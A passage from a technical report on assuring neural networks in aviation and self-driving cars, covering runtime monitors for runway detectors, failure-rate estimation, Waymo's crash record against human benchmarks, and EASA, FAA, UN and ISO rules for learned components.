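A monitor that learns from data makes errors of its own because it learns what is usual from a limited sample. With the most extreme 1% cut off at each end of its four ranges, the second monitor should reject at most 8% of images like those in training, but it rejected 19% of the test images. The test set had different runways and included approaches from outside the cone, so its images differed from the training images more than the thresholds allowed for.

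Moving the thresholds doesn't solve this, because wider ranges reject fewer correct results but miss more errors, and narrower ranges do the opposite. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires either a property that better separates good results from bad ones or a better detector. Needless rejections can also be dangerous, for example if they force an aircraft that is low on fuel to abandon a landing. Guerin and colleagues designed their measures so that a monitor can have a negative safety gain in such cases. They also warn that results for one network and one set of conditions may not carry over to others, much as Terrosi and colleagues found when they retrained a simulated car.

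In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. The results varied a great deal:

- With slight noise, the detector failed on 32% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs caught every error but rejected nearly all of the correct results as well, so the system was safe and useless.
- With slight fog, the detector failed on 24%, hardly worse than before. The same monitor rejected 31% of all images needlessly.
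- With moderate frosted blur, the detector failed on 39%, and the monitor caught only 6 of those 39 percentage points.
- With heavy noise, the detector failed on 82%, and the model-scope monitor caught fewer than 5 points of this.

The last result is the most worrying, because this monitor had done best on ordinary images. It reads the network's internal values, which were also affected by the noise that caused the network's errors. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out damaged images first. That would help with noise but not with frosted blur, which both monitors usually missed.

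Some monitors can use known geometry instead of learned ranges. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellites. When a network locates the four corners of a runway of known dimensions, it produces eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns. The monitor can therefore check the corners against each other, because if one is badly wrong, no position and attitude fit all four. The network also estimates the uncertainty of each point, so the monitor can allow for ordinary imprecision. This is better than checking brightness and edges because it tests the corner locations used to calculate the aircraft's position. It would not detect a consistent mistake, such as locating a parallel runway of the same size.

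### Estimating how often a runway detector fails

Even if engineers can't prove that a detector works or catch most of its errors, they can estimate how often it fails. The simplest way is to simulate random approaches and count the failures, but this is slow when failures are rare. If a detector fails on 0.58% of approaches, 1,000 random simulations will contain about six failures, and the count could easily be three or ten. Reducing the error in the estimated failure rate to about 10% takes some 17,000 simulations.

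Targeted sampling reduces the number of simulations needed to estimate how often a system fails. Engineers simulate the conditions where failures are likely far more often than they occur in reality, then weight the results to correct for this. If condition x has probability P(x) in operation and Q(x) in the simulations, each failure under that condition counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The average over all the simulations estimates the true failure probability.

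Suppose every failure happens in low, distant approaches, which make up 1% of all approaches, and the detector fails on 58% of these. A thousand random simulations would include about ten such approaches. If engineers simulate only low, distant approaches in all 1,000 runs, they will see about 580 failures, each with a weight of 0.01. The estimated overall failure rate is 580 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.0058, with a typical error of less than 3% of that value.

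Engineers don't know in advance where the failures are, so a good method for estimating failure probability has to keep exploring. Moss and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a statistical model to the simulations they have already run and use it to choose the next ones. Some of these explore conditions where the model is uncertain, others trace the boundary between success and failure, and others sample the regions where it predicts failures. For a neural network that detects runways, they estimated a failure probability of about 0.0058, or one in 172. If the detector also failed on 0.1% of ordinary approaches, the true probability would be about 0.0068, and simulations confined to low, distant approaches would miss the difference.

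This estimate of the failure probability is useful because it describes the detector over a range of conditions, whereas a proof of local robustness covers the neighbourhood of one image. Engineers can also use the search to see which conditions cause the failures. But the estimate is for one network in a simulator, and it depends on an assumed mix of approaches. In the invented example, if low, distant approaches made up 2% of the total instead of 1%, the failure probability would double without any change in the detector.

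The failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. The detector that Dario and colleagues tested failed on 20.2% of images, about 35 times as often. But they used different images and required a close match between the boxes, so their detector isn't necessarily 35 times worse.

The figure of 0.0058 is the chance of missing the runway in one picture, which differs from the probability of a crash because an aircraft takes many pictures during an approach and one miss may not matter. Suppose the aircraft is in danger only if the system misses the runway in five pictures in a row. This would happen about seven times in a trillion sequences of five pictures if the misses were independent, and once in 172 if a miss in the first picture always meant a miss in the next four. Independence is a poor assumption because successive pictures show almost the same scene, so engineers would have to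 simulate whole approaches to estimate where the risk lies between these two figures.

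## Judging self-driving cars by their crash record

Engineers can also test a self-driving car as a whole by letting it drive and counting the crashes. This is verification by testing, which uses the car's past driving to support a claim about its future driving. Engineers don't have to write rules in terms of pixels or understand the network's weights, but they do have to test the car over a very long distance.

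The National Academies report defines a system as safe when its risk, which combines the frequency and severity of harm, is below the level society tolerates. For self-driving cars, the usual benchmark is human drivers, so a car counts as safe if it has fewer deaths, injuries or crashes per mile than they do on comparable roads.

People disagree about how much safer than human drivers self-driving cars should be. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought a tenfold improvement would be far too small. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and he said that even 320 due to driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore find it plausible that the target should be a 100-fold or even 1,000-fold improvement on human drivers.

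### How many miles a test needs

Suppose deaths occur at a constant rate of p per mile. The chance that a fleet drives n miles without a death is then e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, engineers need so many miles without a death that a fleet with rate p would manage it only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/p, or about 3/p.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a higher human rate of 1.34 for 2022, which would lower the requirement to about 224 million miles.

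These distances assume that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A small improvement is much harder to demonstrate than a large one. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer at all. About 43 people would die over that distance, compared with 54 at the human rate.

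Aviation's target is even harder to confirm from operating records. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that none is expected in the operational life of an aircraft type, which is up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes. This means a rate of about one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 115,000 years, so even 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need more than a century to accumulate that much operation.

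Even then, engineers would not have 95% confidence. If they start with no information about the failure rate and see no failures in n hours, the chance of another m hours without one is roughly n/(n + m), which is only 50% when m equals n. By the formula for 95% confidence, they would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Less severe harms are more frequent, so they need far less driving:

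| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

The first rate is the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The others are benchmarks that Waymo publishes for the areas where its robotaxis drive. These benchmarks count vehicles involved in crashes, not people hurt.

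### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo also publishes the largest record of driverless crashes. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

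| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury, all crash types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
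| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with a standard method for counts of rare events. For three serious crashes, this method gives a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. For injury crashes of any severity, the range is about 79% to 85%. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

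The reductions have been stable as the mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two earlier peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The first (2024) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The second (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and found that the reduction was largest for crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the newer figures above, the reduction is largest for single-vehicle crashes, followed closely by these intersection crashes.

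Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end collisions than expected with human drivers, but the reduction is smaller than for any other crash type. Rear-end collisions therefore make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash less often than people do.

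Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is very close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but at the national rate human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it may not be the right benchmark for city streets.

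For now, Waymo supplements the record with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but crashes caused by people don't include the mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

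### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would never mention to the police. They dealt with this in four steps:

1. They took the federal crash reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
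2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash. Two more had too little information, which left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. About 22% passed, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.
4. They divided Waymo's crashes by its mileage and compared the rate with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways.

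Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). With only 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone covers reductions of about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Keeping a safe following distance helps a car avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but does little to prevent the vehicle behind from hitting it.

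The results vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90%. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to police. If the police in a city seldom record minor crashes, human drivers there look safer than they are. This problem affects injury crashes less, so they are probably the better measure.

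### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver may be too weak a benchmark for self-driving cars, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, in cars of every age. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a related criticism, that comparing new cars full of sensors with the existing fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

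The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. These figures imply that the newest cars had about 20% fewer such claims than the general fleet, so modern equipment can explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

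Nobody has a matching benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. If careful driving would prevent half of all human injury crashes, Waymo's reduction relative to careful drivers would be 64% instead of 82%. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on current road safety. That is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one would want a comparison with careful drivers.

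The benchmark also includes an estimate of crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The airbag figures use no such correction and show a reduction of 82%. Robotaxis often travel empty and so have fewer people to injure, but this does not explain the airbag result, since their airbags deploy even with nobody inside.

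The narrow range of roads and weather limits the comparison more seriously. It excludes motorways, where Waymo says it has driven only a limited distance, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages.

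The uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes almost entirely from the smaller sample, Waymo's 183 crashes, and counting more human crashes would barely reduce it. Infobae's other objection, that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, is therefore mistaken.

Waymo chose the methods and wrote the papers, but the law requires it to report crashes, other researchers can download the data, and IIHS reached a similar conclusion with a different method. However, Waymo is the only source for the mileage, so IIHS had to use it too. The count of serious injuries also depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if no report has arrived by publication. There are so few serious crashes that one or two missing cases would matter.

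Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who examined the braking assumptions in RSS, objects that overall figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and traffic jams. The crash rate leaves out incidents without a collision, such as a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders.

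### New software and new cities

A crash record helps predict future crashes only if future driving resembles past driving. It may not if a software update changes how the car drives, or if the car moves to a new city with different roads. In a simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, retraining left a car with a different set of crashes, some of them harder for its monitor to prevent.

If engineers counted only the miles driven since the latest update, they would have little evidence for a long time. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version would need about three and a half weeks without a serious injury to show that its serious-injury rate was below that of human drivers, and about 16 months without a death to show the same for deaths. A version replaced sooner would not have driven enough miles for the comparison.

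Waymo avoids this problem by combining the miles from all its versions, but a bad update changes a six-year average slowly. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have about 21 in four weeks instead of the usual 11, which engineers ought to notice. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%.

Waymo replies that researchers have long grouped different versions of a technology, as in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. It also says it assesses every release against its own acceptance criteria before deployment. The first point justifies using the combined crash record to judge the technology in general. A claim about the version now on the road depends on Waymo's assessment of that release, which is separate evidence from the crash record.

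Updates can also make a fleet safer. Freezing the software would keep its past crash record valid as evidence, but it would also leave known faults unrepaired. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running in the meantime.

A fleet in a new city also has too few miles at first for a reliable comparison. In 2025 Waymo left Atlanta out of its comparisons for this reason (Waymo, 2025). By March 2026 its cars had driven 5.4 million miles there without a serious-injury crash. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having none. But the reduction in injury crashes of any severity was 86%, which was already statistically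 significant.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across its five cities, while the human benchmark varies from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks this consistency strengthens the conclusions. The consistency is a good reason to expect similar results in another warm American city, but a much weaker reason to expect them in a city with icy roads.

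### Starting with confidence in the design

Aircraft makers have good reasons to trust a design before testing begins, so they do not test it for 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby describe conservative Bayesian inference, a way to combine this prior confidence with test results. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults and it then runs for n hours without a failure, they can expect about another 10n hours without one.

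A simple version of the calculation shows how this works. Let c be the engineers' confidence, before testing, that the system has no faults. A system without faults never fails, and a faulty one fails at some unknown rate λ per hour. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is

(c + (1 − c)e^(−λ(n+m))) / (c + (1 − c)e^(−λn)).

Since λ is unknown, the engineers conservatively use the value that makes this chance lowest. If c is 95% and m is 10n, the chance is at least 96%. With no prior information, the earlier formula n/(n + m) gives only about 9%.

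Most of the 96% comes from the prior confidence. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, they can be at least 95% confident that it won't fail, even before any testing. If they could justify only 10% confidence, the guaranteed chance would fall to about 16%.

Learned components are difficult to assure because engineers have no written specification to check a large neural network against. Good test results cannot substitute for that check, because engineers would be counting the same evidence twice. Engineers can make a better safety case for a conventional guard, such as one that keeps a drone inside its geofence.

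Prior confidence also lets engineers gather the evidence over a system's life, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may fly only about 100,000 hours in total in its first year, so engineers at first need confidence for only that many hours. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing are enough. If the first year passes without a failure, that record supports confidence in the second year, when more aircraft are flying, and so on.

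Bloomfield and Rushby report that Koopman rejects this method when it relies only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when there is justified prior confidence. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk. They agree that it does, but argue that this is ethically acceptable because the estimated risk is tolerable from the start and falls with experience.

Their answer works for a conventionally assured aircraft. It is weaker for a self-driving car, because the claim that the early risk is tolerable depends on prior confidence that is missing for the car. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove only about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020. Human drivers in the city would have about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so a first year without one was no evidence either way. Pedestrians and other drivers on those roads also did not choose to take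 the early risk.

Waymo, however, cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save more people than waiting years for much safer ones. This assumes that the first cars are safer than human drivers, which early mileage cannot show.

### Counting breaches of lesser rules

Runtime monitors can provide evidence much sooner than crashes do. An assurance case for a self-driving car might claim that the car will not hit pedestrians, with a supporting claim that it stays at least one metre away from them. Most breaches of that distance hurt nobody, but they suggest that something isn't working as intended. Engineers call counts of such breaches safety performance indicators. Johansson and Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite, define these indicators as metrics that set a threshold for whether a claim in the assurance case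 is still valid.

Suppose the assurance case allows one breach of the gap in every 10,000 miles. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week should then have about 57 breaches a day. If an update doubled the rate, engineers would see about 114 on the first day, long before they could detect a change in serious injuries. If a single robotaxi accounts for many of the breaches, its sensors may be dirty or broken. An increase across the fleet suggests a fault in the software or a mistaken assumption in the assurance case.

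Indicators can also cover dangerous behaviour that rarely ends in a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. But a breach matters only if it is related to the harm engineers want to prevent. Cars could keep the one-metre gap more often by braking sharply whenever a pedestrian came near, but more drivers might then hit them from behind. Engineers therefore need to check whether changes in an indicator precede changes in injuries, which again requires crash data.

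The count of breaches also depends on perception. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian doesn't measure the gap between them or record a breach, so a fleet whose perception got worse could appear to be getting safer.

Comparing companies or monitoring the whole industry would require better public data than now exist. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS notes that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for the other robotaxi companies.

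## How aviation and road regulation treats the two approaches

Whether a company may use a learned component in an aircraft or a car depends on what evidence its regulator accepts. Most of the documents on the subject are voluntary standards written by committees of engineers, and few are law. A standard gains force when a regulator accepts it as a "means of compliance", an approved way to show that a product meets the law.

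### A standard for runtime monitors

ASTM International's F3269 is the aviation standard closest to the Simplex arrangement. The first edition, in 2017, covered only uncrewed aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems in general. In the standard, the "complex function" is the untrusted part, which may be a neural network. The designer surrounds it with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

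F3269 requires very little of the learned component, because the safety argument depends on the parts around it. Engineers must develop those parts as rigorously as the hazard warrants. For the geofenced drone, they would have to assure the position check and the braking routine but could replace the steering network without redoing that work.

F3269 allows more credit for a monitor than any other document described here, but it doesn't specify where to draw the fence or how much braking to assume. Engineers have to justify those choices for each aircraft. The standard is also voluntary, so an aviation authority still has to accept it for a particular project.

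### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

Conventional software standards fit neural networks badly. They require tests to exercise every part of the code, which exposes any part that nobody has checked. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every neuron takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Full coverage therefore does not show how thoroughly engineers tested the network.

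The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed such problems in a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA calls the paper's contents a first set of usable objectives. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can refer to these objectives in a Certification Review Item, a document about how one project will handle an unusual question.

The main idea is "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on development to data and training. The company must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs as required, including on inputs it wasn't trained on. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components trained in advance on labelled examples, and none that contain items at assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. EASA also won't lower a learned component's level merely because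 the component is a small part of a larger system.

A monitor outside the learned component can still affect the level assigned to that component. Designers assign levels during the safety assessment of the whole system, and *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) lists monitors and redundancy among the features that the standard for system development covers. In the pattern that Fenn and colleagues describe, a level A monitor may allow a lower level for the network. EASA's restriction therefore gives designers of critical functions a strong reason to add a monitor, even though most of EASA's guidance concerns the learned component.

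The required level also depends on what the component is used for. Luettig and colleagues built a neural network that identifies the lights connected to an aircraft computer. If it mistakes one colour of cabin light for another, passengers are slightly inconvenienced. If it mistakes another device for a light, sending power to that device could start a fire, which counts as catastrophic. Emergency lighting also needs redundant parts of different designs so that a single fault can't disable all of it.

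EASA plans to follow with binding rules in two stages. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second notice, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the regulations of each branch of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) still described the agency as moving toward such domain-specific requirements.

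EASA wrote the first notice in response to the European Union's AI Act. The act applies to aircraft and motor vehicles mostly through each sector's own laws, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. A July 2026 amendment postponed the act's obligations for AI safety components in products to 2 August 2028, which gives the sectors more time to write their rules.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of the concept paper and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be at a remote location or absent. The second issue covers only systems that assist people or work with them.

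### A camera-based landing aid under EASA's guidance

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that finds the runway and shows the pilot where the aircraft is relative to the correct approach path. The concept paper's use cases include a visual landing system that EASA studied with the company Daedalean. This example is simpler, and its numbers are invented.

The company must first establish what the system does and how bad a failure would be. A system that only displays information is a Level 1 application, which assists a human, while one that steers the aircraft under the pilot's supervision is Level 2. A wrong position shown to a pilot descending through cloud could cause a crash, so the safety assessment would probably require assurance level A or B, which EASA won't yet accept. In clear daylight the pilot can see the runway and ignore a bad display, so a lower assurance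 level may be enough. The company therefore limits the system to clear daylight.

That limit becomes part of the operational design domain, along with the types of runway, the distances and the approach angles. The domain determines what data the company needs. If it includes runways with snow along the edges, the company must collect pictures of them or remove snow from the domain. The company must also set quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check that the data meet them. It must document how each version of the network was made, from the raw pictures to the final weights.

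Training and testing come next. The company chooses measures of performance and tests the network on pictures not used in training. EASA also wants a quantified bound on how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. If the network fails in 50 of 10,000 independent test approaches, the measured failure rate is 0.5%, and the company can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.63%. This claim holds only if the test approaches represent those that pilots will fly. Ten thousand pictures from 50 approaches would support a much weaker claim, because pictures from the same approach tend to fail together.

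The company then moves the network from the computers that trained it to the one in the aircraft. To save memory, it might store the weights less precisely, which can change the output slightly. EASA requires evidence that the conversion hasn't made the network worse. If the company later changes the onboard computer, it must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat.

The pilot also needs to understand the output. The display could outline the detected runway on the camera picture, so that the pilot would easily notice if the system had outlined a taxiway instead. A pilot who has time to check the display early in the approach may not have time at the end. At 140 knots, an aircraft is about 77 seconds from the runway at 3 nautical miles, but only 13 seconds away at half a nautical mile. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, warns that simply placing a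 human "in the loop" is not enough.

The network's internal logic will remain partly opaque, and EASA expects additional safety measures in such cases. A conventional monitor could compare the camera's position with satellite navigation and blank the display if the two differ by too much. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance, so the company could propose one but couldn't assume it would replace any of the evidence about training.

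Monitoring continues after approval. The company has to record data for accident investigators and for its own safety assessments. EASA also suggests that authorities ask how the company will detect declining performance and changes in the input data. For instance, if airports repainted their runway markings in a new style, a rise in blanked displays might reveal the problem before a pilot was misled.

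### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA is working in the opposite order, approving particular applications first and writing general guidance later. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles but no detailed certification rules. It recommends that companies use existing safety processes wherever these work and start with functions whose failure would do little harm.

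The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service, and will begin with the learned kind. Winther and Fredriksen are less strict and would let a network keep learning as long as an independent safety function protects the system.

Collins Aerospace tested the process with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power. Collins and the FAA chose it because the pilot makes the decision, so the network needs only level D assurance, the second-lowest level. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an "issue paper", the FAA's document for novel questions about a particular project.

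According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network had to meet the usual assurance requirements even though it was only one part of the software. The project shows that a company can get approval under existing rules for a method of assuring a neural network. It is much weaker evidence that the same could be done for landing or collision avoidance, because this network recommends altitudes, and a poor recommendation mostly wastes fuel.

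The FAA has also supported a more general framework called the Overarching Properties. According to Luettig and colleagues, it requires a company to argue three things: that the behaviour it has defined is what people want, that the implementation matches this definition, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. Companies can propose their own evidence for each, so a guard could support the argument. Without a guard, the third property is hard to show for a neural network, because nobody can identify which weights are extra.

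### A joint standard for learned components

Companies want to avoid assuring the same network separately for each regulator. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, has been writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It covers a learned component's requirements, data, training and verification. Engineers would then check that the network still performs as it did in training and build it into the aircraft using the existing software and hardware standards.

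The standard's first release covers only assurance levels C and D, because the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the scheduled date. The system-level safety assessment would stay largely the same, so a monitor would receive credit there under the usual rules rather than a special rule for machine learning. The standard would be voluntary, and each regulator would have to accept it separately.

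EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network and doesn't adequately cover the finished network. The FAA would have companies set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

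The FAA's objection is good, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. Measurements alone, though, like the crash records described earlier, reveal little about failures too rare to appear in the tests. That may not matter much at level D, but it would at level A, where the committee's failure to agree suggests that neither a good process nor good measurements yet provide enough confidence.

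### Laws on self-driving cars

Road regulators mostly judge the whole vehicle, without separate rules for its learned parts:

| | Safety threshold | What the company must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | Present a safety case, pass audits and tests, and report on vehicles in service | A working party approved the draft in January 2026 for a final vote scheduled for June |
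| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | Obtain authorisation and take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives | Law since May 2024, with the full scheme planned for 2027 |
| US federal law | No "unreasonable risk" to safety, with no set comparison to human drivers | Certify its own vehicles to the federal standards, report crashes and recall defective vehicles | In force, with no federal approval of driving software before sale |

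A UN vehicle regulation binds only the countries that choose to apply it, and those countries recognise one another's approvals. Under the British act, ministers must write a statement of safety principles that sets the threshold. In the United States, the states decide whether driverless cars may operate, while the federal regulator mostly acts after a problem appears, as it did with Waymo and the school buses.

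None of the three specifies how much credit to give a monitor. Under the UN draft, a company could use a monitor as part of its safety case. The American system lets the manufacturer decide whether to use one, so a car with no independent monitor can be legal if it meets the vehicle standards and regulators find no defect.

The British threshold of "careful and competent" driving is stricter than average driving and harder to test. Nobody has a crash rate for careful drivers, so a crash record alone can't show that a car meets it. Regulators will need other evidence, such as simulations of how a careful driver would have handled the same situations.

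An older UN regulation turns careful driving into a formula for one of these situations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If another vehicle cuts in at a lower speed, the system must avoid a collision as long as the time until impact is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows 0.35 seconds before the braking takes effect. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

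This is an operational safety rule written into law, and a monitor could check it just as it checks the following distance in RSS. The regulation requires the car to avoid the collision by any means, so a separate monitor is optional. Like RSS, the formula depends on friction.

### Voluntary standards and supervision without AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds to the existing car standards by covering AI in road vehicles. It describes how to derive safety requirements for a learned component, choose its data, test it and watch it in service. Engineers then combine the evidence into an assurance argument. They can use monitors and backup systems, among other measures, but they still need evidence about the learned component wherever the argument depends on it.

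UL 4600 covers autonomous products as a whole. The National Academies describe it as a safety-case standard in which every claim needs evidence and an argument connecting the two. It sets no maximum crash rate and favors neither monitors nor verification. A company that relies on a monitor has to argue that the monitor works, including when the main system's perception fails, and it should collect safety performance indicators. The third edition, from 2023, added autonomous trucks.

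Both standards are voluntary. They can still matter in a contract or a court case, where someone may ask why a company ignored them.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, draws the line between the two approaches more explicitly. It applies to AI in safety-related systems of any kind and sorts AI technology into three classes:

1. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed with existing functional-safety standards. A small decision tree that a person can read in full would be a plausible example.
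2. Class II technology can't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
3. Class III technology can't meet them, and nobody has identified a sufficient set of extra methods.

The report classifies the uses of AI separately. A network that decides when to trigger emergency braking is part of the safety function, so it needs far more assurance than one that steers a drone behind a conventional guard. The steering network can still affect safety indirectly by making the guard act more often. In the lowest-risk uses, engineers have isolated the AI so thoroughly that it can't affect safety.

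One architecture in TR 5469 uses a supervision function to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. If that function uses no AI, engineers can develop it under the ordinary standards, even when the component it supervises belongs to Class III. This approach follows the Simplex idea and has the same limitations.

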